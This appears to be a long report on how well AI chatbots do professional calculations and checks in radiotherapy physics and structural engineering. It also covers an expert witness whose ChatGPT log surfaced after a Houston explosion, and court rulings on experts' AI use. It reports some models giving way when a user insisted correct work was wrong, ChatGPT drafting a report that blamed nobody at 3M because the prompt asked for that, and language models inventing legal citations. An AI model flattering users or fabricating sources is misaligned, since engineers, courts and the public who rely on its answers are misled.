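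When the researchers translated the questions into English, however, DeepSeek's score fell 23 points to 76.9%, even though the physics was the same. GPT-5.4's score changed much less, to 61.5%. The questions came from a book on public sale that includes the answers, so DeepSeek may have seen many of them in training. Zhu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about training data from the drop. Some of the drop may come from the translation itself, or from questions that depend on Chinese guidelines and textbooks. But a drop this large makes DeepSeek's original score poor evidence that it understands quality assurance.

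GPT-5.4's low score may also understate its ability. The instructions allowed only a letter as the answer, and the Mayo experiments had shown how much answering without an explanation can lower scores on calculations. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5 is OpenAI's current model.

### What an exam leaves out

The right answer to a physicist's question can depend on the machine, the patient and the hospital's rules. For example, the distance factor described earlier doesn't apply if a department calibrates its beam at the isocentre, so the correct answers at two hospitals with identical machines can differ by about 3%. If the physicist omits the calibration set-up from the question, the chatbot's answer will rest on a guess about it.

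Other local knowledge is harder to put into a question. Wei and colleagues point out that physicists often consult equipment manuals, manufacturers' specifications and internal protocols. A national exam can't include these. The Japanese study also had to drop the questions that used images, although much of a real treatment plan is images.

Even within the Mayo exam, the questions closest to practice were the hardest for the models. In the 2024 retest, every model missed the same eight questions at least once. Only one involved a calculation. The other seven drew on clinical knowledge, such as American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) reports and hands-on experience.

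Holmes and colleagues thought it highly improbable that GPT-4 could do a medical physicist's job. They concluded that if the model could still beat physicists on a certification-style exam, the exam must test rather superficial knowledge, and they suggested that their own profession reconsider how it certifies people.

*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) instead used real questions that doctors in the radiotherapy departments of a group of European hospitals had come across in their work. Three senior specialists and a medical version of Llama 3 answered 50 of these questions, and the doctors judged the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They considered 16% of the model's answers potentially harmful, compared with 13% of the specialists', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

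The specialists' 13% is perhaps the more surprising figure. It suggests that real questions often have no agreed answer, or that experts replying briefly to a colleague leave out things that matter. Testing only the model would have made it look more dangerous relative to people than it was. The questions came from doctors, though, so the study is only indirect evidence about physics.

### Can a model check a colleague's work?

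Current models vary widely in how well they do physics calculations, and the best are better than an exam score can show. The 12 models that Nusrat tested in October 2026 scored between 33.3% and 100% on calculations, and four of them scored at least 99.3%. The marking scheme counted nine of these four models' answers as wrong. Five contained real errors, three of which were misplaced decimal points in a calibration dose. In the other four answers, the model had followed the official report on shielding where Nusrat's question misstated the report or left something unspecified.

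He also tested the models as checkers, which is closer to how a cautious department might use them. Each problem came with either a colleague's full worksheet or only the final result. Half were correct, and the other half contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. Many of the errors were large, and a checker that did no calculation could have caught 37% of them.

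Most calculations in a hospital are correct, so even at these rates, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 calculations in 1,000 are wrong. A model with a 96.7% detection rate and a 4% false-alarm rate would catch nearly all of the 10, but it would also flag about 40 of the 990 correct ones, so four out of five alarms would be false. For weaker models that saw only the final result, Nusrat estimates that at most 9% of alarms would be real. Physicists who keep getting false alarms may soon start ignoring them.

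Nusrat then ran a smaller, exploratory test on the missing distance factor. The three best models he tried caught the omission in all 20 faulty worksheets, while three weaker ones each accepted 16 to 18 of them. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, approved most of the worksheets that left the factor out, although it had used the factor in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 used the factor in all 20 of its own calculations but still accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number.

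A physicist who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should therefore probably not show it the first answer. Asking a model such as Opus 5.5 for a fresh calculation and comparing the two numbers would have exposed the missing factor every time. This is also closer to the separate calculation that the profession already recommends. It still wouldn't catch a wrong depth or field size typed into the question, since the model would use the same figure. Nusrat did not test errors of that kind.

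### An assistant built on the profession's reports

Physicists have also tried building their own tools. For RTPhy-ChatBot, the Beijing prototype described earlier, Wei and colleagues split the AAPM reports into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program converts a physicist's question in the same way, finds the passages that match it best, ranks them again for relevance and passes them to a small version of Llama 3, which writes an answer from them and names the reports they came from. A hospital can run the whole system on its own computers without sending data elsewhere.

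Three senior physicists scored RTPhy-ChatBot's answers to 20 questions without knowing which system had written them. It averaged 4.0 out of 5, the same as GPT-4o, but did far better on some questions about exact standards. When asked for the image contrast standards of three types of scanner, it scored 5.0, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored 1.0.

The tool's advantage was not consistent, even on topics its documents covered. On a question about the permitted error in one kind of treatment planning software, which an AAPM report covers, it scored 2.3 and GPT-4o scored 5.0. Access to the right document doesn't guarantee that the program will find the right passage or that the model will use it properly. Twenty questions are also too few to show where the tool is reliable, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Wei and colleagues would like to add equipment manuals and internal protocols,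 which would cover some of what exams leave out.

Another approach gives the language model less to do. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, describe a system for evaluating treatment plans that they tested on 614 plans. Conventional software compares the doses with the limits in the treatment protocol, and the language model only writes up the results. In tests of the complete system, the write-ups agreed with the software every time. A missing distance factor is much less of a worry in this design, because the language model never calculates the dose. However, someone has to build and maintain the conventional software, and free chatbots don't include it.

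### Who did the work

Nearly all the people who made these tests and tools worked at hospitals or universities. The Mayo Clinic's exam came from its radiotherapy department, and the people who took it were volunteers. The European doctors who supplied and judged the real clinical questions also worked without pay. The Japanese study came from a university department, and RTPhy-ChatBot from a hospital and a university. The main exception is the Chinese exam study, which had a co-author at a quantum technology company. No author lists a developer of the tested models as an employer.

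Some of the work had outside funding. Wang and colleagues, for example, thank the US National Cancer Institute and three private funds. But the tests also took a lot of time from physicists and doctors who had patients to look after, and a small profession has few people to share the work of a full test.

This arrangement has produced a surprising amount of evidence for so small a field, but irregularly. The Mayo group's retest came more than a year after its first exam, and the Japanese results appeared months after the researchers had tested the models. Developers release new models faster than that, and nobody in the profession has a duty to test each one.

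Nusrat has made repeat testing easier. He wrote his benchmark with an AI coding assistant. Software marks the answers, so testing another model doesn't require a panel of physicists. Any hospital can run the 300 practice calculations he has published. He keeps the real test questions secret so that models can't learn them, and he scores models on request.

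## Structural engineers and calculations by chatbot

Structural engineers work out how strong each beam, column and connection in a building or bridge has to be. A mistake can stay hidden for years, because a floor with too little steel may hold until it has to carry its full load. Many engineers now use AI at work, but surveys show only roughly how many use it for structural calculations.

### What engineers use AI for

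In a survey by NCSEA, the American council of structural engineers' associations, almost 30% of respondents used AI tools weekly or daily. About 26% worked for organisations with a formal AI policy, and about 67% were interested in adopting AI if they got the right tools and training. The council's announcement doesn't give the survey's date or number of respondents. If the survey is more than a year old, the share using AI weekly or daily is probably higher now.

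A much higher figure comes from Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), a survey of 402 engineers and students. The two figures aren't really comparable, because Omni Calculator counted any use in work or study, covered all branches of engineering, and included students, who don't sign off buildings. The company runs a website of calculators, and its report ends by recommending them to engineers who need more precision than AI offers. It therefore has a commercial interest in its finding that only 6% trust AI results without hesitation, though the finding may well be true.

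Another 89% told the company that they trust a result only after checking it. To check, 52% of respondents do a quick hand calculation, and 29% look in textbooks and manuals. The engineers reported these habits themselves, and a quick hand calculation misses some kinds of error.

Much of this use is office work that doesn't affect a building's safety. NCSEA mentions internal administration among the common tasks, along with design optimisation and sustainability. STRUCTURE magazine's *ChatGPT in Structural Engineering* suggested using the chatbot to write reports, or to explain to a cost-conscious client why a more crowded room needs a stronger and more expensive structure. But Engineering New Zealand, the country's professional body, encourages engineers to go further by listing "repetitive calculations, like factored loads" among the things AI can do. A factored load is the expected load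 multiplied by a safety factor, and every later step of a design depends on it. The headline figures of the two surveys don't show how many engineers use a chatbot for such calculations.

### A wrong answer that balances

Suppose a 6 m beam is built into a wall at one end and rests on a prop at the other. It carries 20 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, or 120 kN in all, roughly the weight of 12 tonnes. The engineer needs to know the upward force R at the prop and the bending moment M at the wall, which is the turning effort the wall must supply to keep the end of the beam from rotating.

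For the beam to stay still, the turning effects about the wall have to cancel. The load acts on average 3 m from the wall, so it turns the beam with 120 × 3 = 360 kNm. The prop, 6 m away, resists with 6R, and the wall supplies the rest:

6R + M = 360

This is one equation with two unknowns. Balancing the vertical forces doesn't help, because it adds a third unknown, the upward force at the wall. Engineers call such a structure statically indeterminate because they can't calculate what each support carries from the balance of forces alone.

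The missing equation comes from how the beam bends. Without the prop, the free end would sink by wL⁴/8EI, where w is the load per metre, L the length and EI the stiffness of the beam. The prop pushes the end back up by RL³/3EI. Because the prop keeps the end level, the two movements must be equal, which gives R = 3wL/8 = 45 kN. The moment at the wall is then 360 − 270 = 90 kNm.

Suppose a chatbot answers that the prop carries 60 kN and the moment is zero. The turning effects cancel, because six times 60 is 360, and the vertical forces balance, with 60 kN at each end. The answer passes an equilibrium check, but it is the answer for a beam that rests freely on both supports.

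A prop force of 60 kN fails a check on deflection. For a steel beam with a stiffness of 30,000 kNm², the load alone would lower the free end by 108 mm, and a force of 60 kN would raise it by 144 mm. The end would then be 36 mm above the prop that is supposed to hold it up.

An engineer who accepted the answer would design the connection at the wall for a vertical force of 60 kN and no bending, when it has to resist 75 kN and 90 kNm. The middle of the beam would be stronger than necessary, because the engineer would design it for 90 kNm when the correct figure is about 51 kNm. If the connection can stretch without breaking, it may pass some of its load to the middle and the beam may survive, but a brittle connection could crack or snap before that happens.

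An experienced engineer would probably notice a zero moment at a built-in end. But 50 kN and 60 kNm also balance, and neither looks odd. The working can be consistent from line to line and still describe the wrong situation, like the radiotherapy calculation without its distance factor.

### Fifteen attempts by GPT-5

Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan, of San Diego State University, tested ChatGPT on five statically indeterminate structures for STRUCTURE magazine. They used GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest public model, including its more advanced Thinking and Pro versions. For each problem, they gave it a picture of the structure and told it to think thoroughly and satisfy "governing physics and compatibility requirements". Compatibility means that the parts of a structure must still fit together after they bend, and the answer of 60 kN does not meet this requirement.

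ChatGPT made three independent attempts at each of the five problems. Dowell, who has spent decades on hand calculation, solved them by hand with a method of his own. Whenever ChatGPT's answer differed from his, the two researchers checked his with another hand method.

ChatGPT read the drawings well, even a rough sketch, and picked up the lengths, loads, supports and differing stiffnesses of the members. It then chose a classical method, wrote a Python program and ran it. In one case it used a different method in each of its three attempts. Yet it often got the wrong answer, sometimes by a wide margin, and it failed on problems that it had solved in another attempt.

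The errors probably arose mainly when ChatGPT turned the structure into equations and code, not in the arithmetic, which Python does reliably. They varied from one attempt to the next, whereas GPT-4 mostly repeated its mistakes each time it took the Mayo Clinic's physics exam. An engineer who asked GPT-5 three times and got three different reactions would at least know that something was wrong.

Fifteen attempts are too few to give an error rate, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Dowell and Shajihan also gave ChatGPT no help once it had started, and they expect guidance would have improved its results. They think ChatGPT would be more useful for preparing the input to established analysis programs, with an engineer checking the materials, supports and loads.

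### Engineering benchmarks

Larger tests also suggest that models are weak at setting up problems. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,760 engineering problems at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered more than 80% of the problems with several steps and a single answer. Most models did best when the researchers removed the engineering context and left only the mathematics, which suggests that translating a description into equations was harder for them than solving the equations.

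The hardest level had 43 open-ended tasks, such as planning a system that balances cost against safety. The best models scored about 7.0 on these, while people averaged 8.74. The people were top students and prizewinners in modelling competitions, so the gap between the models and an ordinary engineer doing day-to-day work may be smaller.

*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on building work with 4,800 questions in Chinese, most of them written by engineers. The models were good at recalling building codes and terminology but much weaker at reasoning, calculation and reading the tables in the codes. One question asks for the highest compression that the Chinese earthquake code allows in a certain kind of wall. The limit depends on the conditions, and a model that reads the wrong row of the table will return a plausible but wrong number.

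Both benchmarks date from September 2025, and the models in them are now well behind the best. The most recent results, from *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026), are far better. It tested 13 models in October 2026 on 200 trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars joined at their ends. GPT-6 Astra got 97.0% right, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 95.0%. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 answered only 14% of the statics questions from an American engineering exam.

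The weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 64.5%. The same company released it in the same month as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model's release date and maker are poor guides to how well it will do. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0%, below Claude Opus 5 at 91.5%, although the two ran with different settings. Only 49 of the 200 problems were solved by all 13 models.

Every truss in the test was statically determinate, so the balance of forces alone determines the answer. An engineer can catch any wrong set of forces by checking that they balance at each joint. In the propped beam, wrong forces can also balance, so this check can miss them. A score of 97% on trusses doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra would get that beam right.

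Real projects also have their own rules. In Conffab's *Your AI Can't Engineer (Yet)*, a June 2026 talk, Theodoros Galanos of the engineering consultancy Aurecon described a foundation problem that included every input needed. Grok 4.3 missed the answer by about 20% because it used a textbook formula instead of the project's own table. In another problem, Galanos left out the walking speed needed to calculate a clearance. The model assumed a value instead of requesting it, and handled the problem differently in each of three attempts.

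Galanos built a benchmark, ACBench, with support from Aurecon, a company with about 4,000 engineers. Its first version has 552 calculation tasks from five disciplines, and none of the 15 models he tested got full marks. He did not test some leading models. He also found bugs in his own marking software, so a low score may be due to the benchmark rather than the model. Even so, his foundation example resembles the problem radiotherapy physicists have with local calibration.

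### Handing the arithmetic to other software

Engineers have used analysis programs since about 1980, and several research groups now connect language models to them. The language model interprets the request, and the conventional software computes the forces. SINTEF's *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations* describes GeoMCP, a system that relies on published formulas for soil and foundation calculations. SINTEF wants an engineer to be able to trace each formula to its source, get the same result the next day and defend the choice of method, which a chatbot working alone does not ensure.

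Writing the input for an analysis program is itself difficult. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write complete input files for SAP2000, a widely used program. Each AI made ten attempts at each of ten building frames, and none of the files correctly modeled the building.

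Many of the files failed because SAP2000 accepts only exact table names. It could load just 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. The models also made geometric mistakes, which are worse, because a file that won't load wastes time but harms nobody. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 stretched an atrium across the full width of the building.

Geng and colleagues then split the work among several smaller language models, each with a narrow job such as placing columns or assigning loads. Ordinary code checked the geometry for duplicate points and unconnected members. This system got 90% of its attempts right, at a cost of about 20 cents each, even though its language models were cheaper than GPT-5.4. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because its instructions included a template of SAP2000's commands, while the two general models had only the description of the building. Its failures are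 also the kind that worry engineers most. It sometimes left out a load or gave a column the properties of a beam, and SAP2000 will analyse such a building without showing an error.

A different approach uses conventional software to check designs as well as to do the calculations. In a system that Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built for designing structures to code, a language model proposes the dimensions of a structure. A finite-element program then calculates the stresses and deflections by dividing the structure into small pieces and computing how each one deforms. A code checker lists every limit the design exceeds and by how much, and the language model tries again, up to ten times. Over 44 cases, this process raised the share of designs that met the code from 56.8% to 98.6%. Switching between two language models made no detectable difference, so most of the improvement seems to come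 from the checker.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on whole buildings, with and without the independent judge. When a language model decided which designs to accept and everything else stayed the same, 58.43% of the accepted designs broke the code.

The results also depend heavily on which checks the software runs. With one of the language models, 91% of the system's answers passed the code checks it was designing against, but only 61% passed when the researchers simulated recorded earthquakes that the system had not seen.

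Analysis software would solve the propped beam instantly and correctly if the language model described it correctly. If the language model entered a hinge at the wall instead of a built-in end, the software would return 60 kN and zero moment, which is correct for the beam as entered. Luo and colleagues guard against this by showing the user a drawing of the structure, with its supports and loads, before the analysis starts. This works as long as the user checks the drawing properly.

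### Advice from the engineering bodies

Professional bodies disagree about whether a chatbot should calculate at all. *Calculation models*, guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior who is too confident to ask for help. It recommends that they ask the model for one formula at a time and the clause of the design standard it comes from, look up that clause, and do the calculation themselves.

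The Institution bases its advice on the claim that language models cannot yet calculate reliably. As support, it prints an answer that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, gave in 2025 when asked about its own reliability. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and GPT-4 was already an old model. The claim is now too broad, given GPT-6 Astra's results on trusses. The advice is still sensible for indeterminate structures, where there is much less published evidence on current models and a wrong answer is harder to spot.

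Engineering New Zealand allows engineers to use AI for repetitive calculations and suggests that firms start with free tools on work that doesn't go to clients. It tells engineers to verify all key outputs and to record in the project files where and how they used AI. Such a record would make errors much easier to trace. Both bodies agree that engineers who use AI remain responsible for the work.

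Building services engineers, who design heating, ventilation and electrical systems, are at an earlier stage. Their British institution, CIBSE, set up a working group of engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. The group's first objective was a position statement. Traviss (2026) reported its publication on 9 November 2026 in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* and said it covers opportunities, risks and safeguards. The group has also been working on a framework for validation and accountability, according to FM Business Daily's *Shaping the future of building services in 2026* (2026).

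Neither IStructE nor Engineering New Zealand tells engineers which models do well on which calculations. This is a large omission, because models' scores on the same trusses range from 64.5% to 97.0%. An engineer who follows the guidance still has to choose a model with little information about its accuracy.

### Independent checking

IStructE is firmest about checking. It strongly discourages using a language model to approve a design without human review, and wants a competent, professionally qualified engineer to accept responsibility for every check. The British standard for major roads and bridges sorts checks into categories, and the higher categories require the checker to be independent of the designer. For these, IStructE says the designer must record which language model the design team used, and the checker should not use the same one.

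This rule is harder to follow than it looks because many firms' in-house tools are built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A designer and a checker with differently branded software may be using the same model and be exposed to the same errors.

Current models seem good at finding simple errors. Apostolakis and colleagues planted one mistake in each of a set of worked truss solutions, and every model they tested found at least 90.4% of the mistakes. But the test was easy, because the solutions were neatly typeset and the mistake was nearly always in one of the first two steps.

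The models were much less reliable when the user pushed back. The researchers gave each model a correct solution from a student who insisted it was wrong and said the professor and the textbook had a different answer. Among problems that each model had solved correctly, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, second best at solving the trusses, confirmed only 78.0% of the correct work. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask a neutral question about correct solutions, so some rejections may be due to a general tendency to find fault rather than to the student's pressure.

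If a senior engineer wrongly doubts a junior's calculation, the chatbot might agree with the senior engineer. This would usually waste time rather than make a structure unsafe. The benchmark didn't test the more dangerous case, in which an engineer insists that a wrong calculation is right.

### Errors on record

Engineers in Britain can report safety problems to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a voluntary scheme that has published more than 1,000 reports in over twenty years. Several concern ordinary software. IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab that a contractor built with less than half the reinforcement it needed, after errors in a computer model. The slab cracked and needed significant strengthening. Nobody had verified the output with basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model.

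Other errors were caught in time. ICE's *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* recounts how a building control officer noticed in 2016 that designs kept repeating the same miscalculation, which was caused by a flaw in the design software. In April 2026 CROSS published a report about a steel section with wrong data in a program's database. Engineers had trouble with plausible but wrong numbers from computers long before chatbots. Those programs repeat a flaw consistently, which is how the officer noticed it. GPT-5's errors in Dowell and Shajihan's test changed from one attempt to the next, so they would leave no such pattern.

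No CROSS report appears to attribute a structural error to a chatbot. If investigators had traced a collapse to one, the news would probably have spread widely, so the lack of such news is some evidence that chatbots have not yet caused a major disaster of this kind. The lack of reports is weak evidence about smaller errors. People can attribute an error to a chatbot only if they know the designer used one, and many firms have no policy that would require a record. Buildings also take years to go from calculation to full load, and safety margins can hide a mistake for much longer. Reporting to CROSS is voluntary, so licensing boards may know of cases that it has not received.

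The lack of reported collapses also cannot show that chatbot calculations have been sound, because independent checkers may have caught the bad ones before anyone built from them. Nobody publishes a count of the errors that checkers catch. Such a count would be better evidence of the risk than the lack of collapses is, and firms could start one from the project records that Engineering New Zealand already recommends keeping.

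## An engineer's ChatGPT record after a Houston explosion

Engineers seldom publish what they ask a chatbot, but a lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston made one engineer's conversations public. The manufacturer 3M had hired him as an expert witness, and the people suing 3M obtained about 350 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT.

### The explosion and the gas detectors

Watson Grinding and Manufacturing coated metal parts with spray guns that burned propylene gas. During the night of 23 January 2020, a rubber hose in one of its coating booths came off its fitting, and propylene filled the building. Shortly before 4:30 the next morning, an employee went in and probably switched on the lights, which ignited the gas. The explosion killed two employees, and a neighbour died of his injuries two weeks later. It affected more than 450 buildings, according to *Fatal Propylene Release and Explosion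 at Watson Grinding* (2023), a report by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents.

The CSB blamed a worn, badly crimped hose, an open valve and an alarm system that did not work. The hose's manufacturer did not recommend that grade of hose for propylene. Nobody had closed the manual valve at the storage tank the evening before, so gas kept flowing all night.

The alarm system should have caught the leak anyway. When a detector in a booth sensed propylene, it was supposed to signal a controller, which would sound an alarm, start an exhaust fan and close the valves in the booth and at the tank. But Watson Grinding had disconnected the detectors from the controller several years earlier. Contractors who came to calibrate the detectors warned about this in writing in 2013, 2016 and 2019. Managers discussed the problem again two weeks before the explosion but did not fix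 it in time.

Homeowners who sued 3M alleged that it had not properly serviced the gas detection system (Koebler, 2026, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*). The claim concerned calibration work by a 3M technician (Swift, 2026, *AI prompts in discovery*). To calibrate a detector, a technician exposes it to a known concentration of gas and corrects the reading. This shows that the sensor measures properly, but not that its signal reaches the rest of the system, so a perfectly calibrated detector with a disconnected cable will not set off an alarm.

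Much therefore depends on how far the technician's duty went. Martínez (2026) reports in *3M's Disputed Role In Factory Explosion Heard By Texas Jury* that, at another trial over the explosion, businesses argued that 3M's servicing had failed to ensure that the alarms worked, while 3M blamed the plant's "culture of carelessness". The CSB attributed the disconnection and the failure to repair it to Watson Grinding, which gives 3M's argument some support. But the law bars anyone from using the CSB's findings in a suit for damages, so the two sides' own experts matter more.

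### What the engineer asked for

3M's expert was a mechanical engineer. He charged $475 an hour, a total of $90,000, for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*. He had to give an opinion on whether the technician had met the standard of care, meaning what a competent technician would have done in the same position.

On 10 June he asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. The report was to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion" and, according to Irish Legal News' *US*, how his background suited him to give the opinion. ChatGPT returned a draft 17 minutes later. The draft described assigning legal fault as a matter for the court but gave 3M "0% technical causative responsibility".

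The plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious of a five-page exhibit called a "citation overlay" because it read as though AI had written it. They stopped the engineer's deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs. Large parts of his report were identical to ChatGPT's initial output. The plaintiffs put ChatGPT's share at more than 80%, according to *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (Spady, 2026). 3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand. He admitted that ChatGPT had written most of the report but stood by his credentials.

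In August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and assigned 30% of the responsibility to 3M, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from Arnold & Itkin, a plaintiffs' law firm. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

3M lost badly in an earlier trial without the ChatGPT prompts, so it is doubtful that the prompts lost it the later case. In November 2025 a jury awarded $118 million to seven other victims (Jones, 2025, *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims*). That jury gave 3M 49% of the fault, according to a release from the plaintiffs' lawyers on EZ Newswire, which is more than 3M's share at the trial where jurors heard about the prompts. The plaintiffs were different and the evidence may have been too, so the comparison can't show what effect the prompts had.

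### A biased request, an unfamiliar photograph and a missing error

NCSEA's survey of structural engineers would count someone like him only as a weekly or daily AI user. The log records his questions, when he asked them and ChatGPT's answers, and his report shows what he kept. Together they leave no doubt that a professional has used a general-purpose model for the substance of a technical opinion when a great deal of money depended on the result.

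Press coverage has tended not to distinguish between several things that may have gone wrong. The most obvious is that the engineer told ChatGPT which conclusion to reach. Giving a junior colleague the same instruction would be just as wrong, and a more accurate model would not fix the problem. Swift points out that people have long suspected paid experts of writing what the client wants, which is usually impossible to prove. A human assistant can take a hint, but the engineer had to tell ChatGPT explicitly what he wanted.

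A more charitable reading is that he studied the evidence, decided that 3M was blameless and then wanted help with the writing. At his hourly rate, $90,000 pays for about 190 hours of work, and a log of typed questions doesn't show what he read or inspected in that time. A forensic accountant writing for AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' professional body, says an expert may use AI to draft language so long as the report completely reflects the expert's own opinion. Whether this report did depends mostly on what the engineer thought before 10 June. The request to show that his background suited him to the task does little to support the charitable reading.

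ChatGPT went along with the request, where a more careful assistant might have asked for the technician's service records before assigning anyone a percentage. In the truss test described earlier, some models also gave in when a user insisted that correct work was wrong, though others rarely did. Agreeing too readily with a user is a different weakness from getting the engineering wrong.

The engineer also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT, "what am I looking at?" He may have wanted a caption, or wanted to see whether ChatGPT would agree with him. If he did not know, he was like a doctor asking about a disease outside his specialty. This is the most revealing prompt in the log about off-label use. Tests on beams, trusses and building codes are no evidence that a model can recognise a particular gas detector from a photograph, let alone tell whether it is wired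 to a controller.

This use was only indirectly safety-critical, because the expert report was written six years after the explosion. If the report was wrong, other companies could still learn the wrong lesson about what their technicians should check. The same question would be directly safety-critical if a technician asked it in a working plant.

Nobody appears to have documented a technical mistake by ChatGPT. The published accounts don't report that it misidentified the equipment or misdescribed how the detection system worked. The jury rejected the figure of 0%, but that figure came from the engineer's prompt, and jurors were dividing up responsibility rather than judging the technical accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Checking for technical errors would require comparing those answers with the photographs, the service records and the design of the system. The log is good evidence of use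 and of poor professional conduct, but it provides hardly any evidence of how well ChatGPT does this kind of work.

### What two courts asked about reliability

Courts have their own tests for expert evidence, and two rulings on experts who used AI reached opposite results. New York state courts ask whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

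The New York case, *Matter of Weber*, concerned a trust that held a rental property in the Bahamas worth $485,000. An expert witness had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to help calculate the damages, but he could not recall what he had typed. In October 2024 the judge tried to reproduce the calculation by asking Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 in a certain investment fund would have grown to. The answers were roughly $948,000, $949,000 and $951,000, and none matched the expert's figure. The judge found the testimony on damages not credible. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can decide whether to admit it.

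The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, a tenth of the error from leaving out the distance factor in the radiotherapy example. The judge was troubled that they differed at all, because a calculation from fixed prices and dates should give the same result every time. That is a fair objection to the evidence, but the differences are a poor measure of Copilot's accuracy, because three runs of a single question can't give an error rate and the judge didn't need to establish the correct sum.

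The expert's bigger problem was that he could not show his working. The accountant writing for AICPA & CIMA compares AI with junior staff, whose work a testifying expert must verify and understand well enough to explain under questioning. The expert would have met that standard with a spreadsheet of fund prices, even if Copilot had helped build it.

The other ruling came from a federal court in New York, in a case about an axe. The plaintiff injured his nose and eye when the head came off. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes his expert's opinion that the glue between the head and handle was too weak and that a pin through both would be safer. After finishing his report, the expert asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head, and its answer matched his opinion. The defendant argued that using ChatGPT made the expert's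 testimony unreliable. The court admitted the testimony because he had formed his opinion from his own experience before consulting ChatGPT.

Here the court looked at the basis for the expert's opinion. The expert's reasons for using a pin would have been just as good if ChatGPT had recommended stronger glue, so ChatGPT's agreement added very little. Pinning a tool head to its handle is an old and widely described technique, and one correct answer about a hammer doesn't show how well ChatGPT would do on a less familiar joint.

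Both courts were judging a witness, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from the rulings about whether either chatbot is dependable. Copilot's figure might have been accurate to the dollar and still useless as evidence, and ChatGPT might have been wrong about hammers without harming the axe expert's case. A test of the model would need many questions with known answers, like Nusrat's dose calculations, and no judge has the time or occasion to run one.

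The Houston engineer did the reverse of what the axe expert did, getting a draft from ChatGPT early and using it for most of the report. Expertise in the right field isn't a sufficient safeguard either. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a Stanford professor's declaration on the dangers of AI-generated deepfakes in *Kohls v. Ellison* cited two academic articles that do not exist. He had drafted it with a language model, and the court excluded it. Dyer, Karim and Park write in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (2025) that the consequences of such errors range from a mild admonishment to the loss of the expert's whole opinion.

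### Will more logs come to light?

American courts have begun to let the other side in a lawsuit see AI prompts. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group, the Conservation Law Foundation, to hand over the prompts behind its expert's report in a suit against Shell. This was apparently the first federal decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026). The expert, a historian of science, had used GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents. A district judge upheld the order in November, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). He reasoned that prompts that determine what an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinion. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, but it has no complete record of the prompts.

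Swift doubts that logs as revealing as the Houston engineer's will keep appearing. Experts who know that a court may read their prompts can avoid the company account, or ask for five versions of an argument and choose the one they like, so that the log doesn't show what they wanted. If he is right, future logs will look better even if experts' behavior hasn't improved.

One lawsuit also can't show how common this is. The log surfaced because a lawyer noticed an odd exhibit in a case with tens of millions of dollars at stake. The lawyer would have had nothing to notice if the engineer had asked ChatGPT neutral questions, checked the answers and written the report himself, or if he had slanted the report just as badly but rewritten it more thoroughly. Nobody knows how many experts do either.

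Routine disclosure could provide a better estimate. Researchers could choose a set of cases before anyone had seen the prompts, record what experts asked chatbots, and count how many experts used one and how many of the answers were wrong. The count would still cover only work that ended up in court, but it would include careful users as well as careless ones.

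## A lawyer outside his field: Mata v. Avianca and what followed

It remains unclear whether ChatGPT got any of the engineering wrong in the Houston case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injured knee, ChatGPT invented court decisions and a lawyer cited them to a federal court in New York. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes a lawyer working in two unfamiliar fields, with a research service that gave him limited access to the cases he needed.

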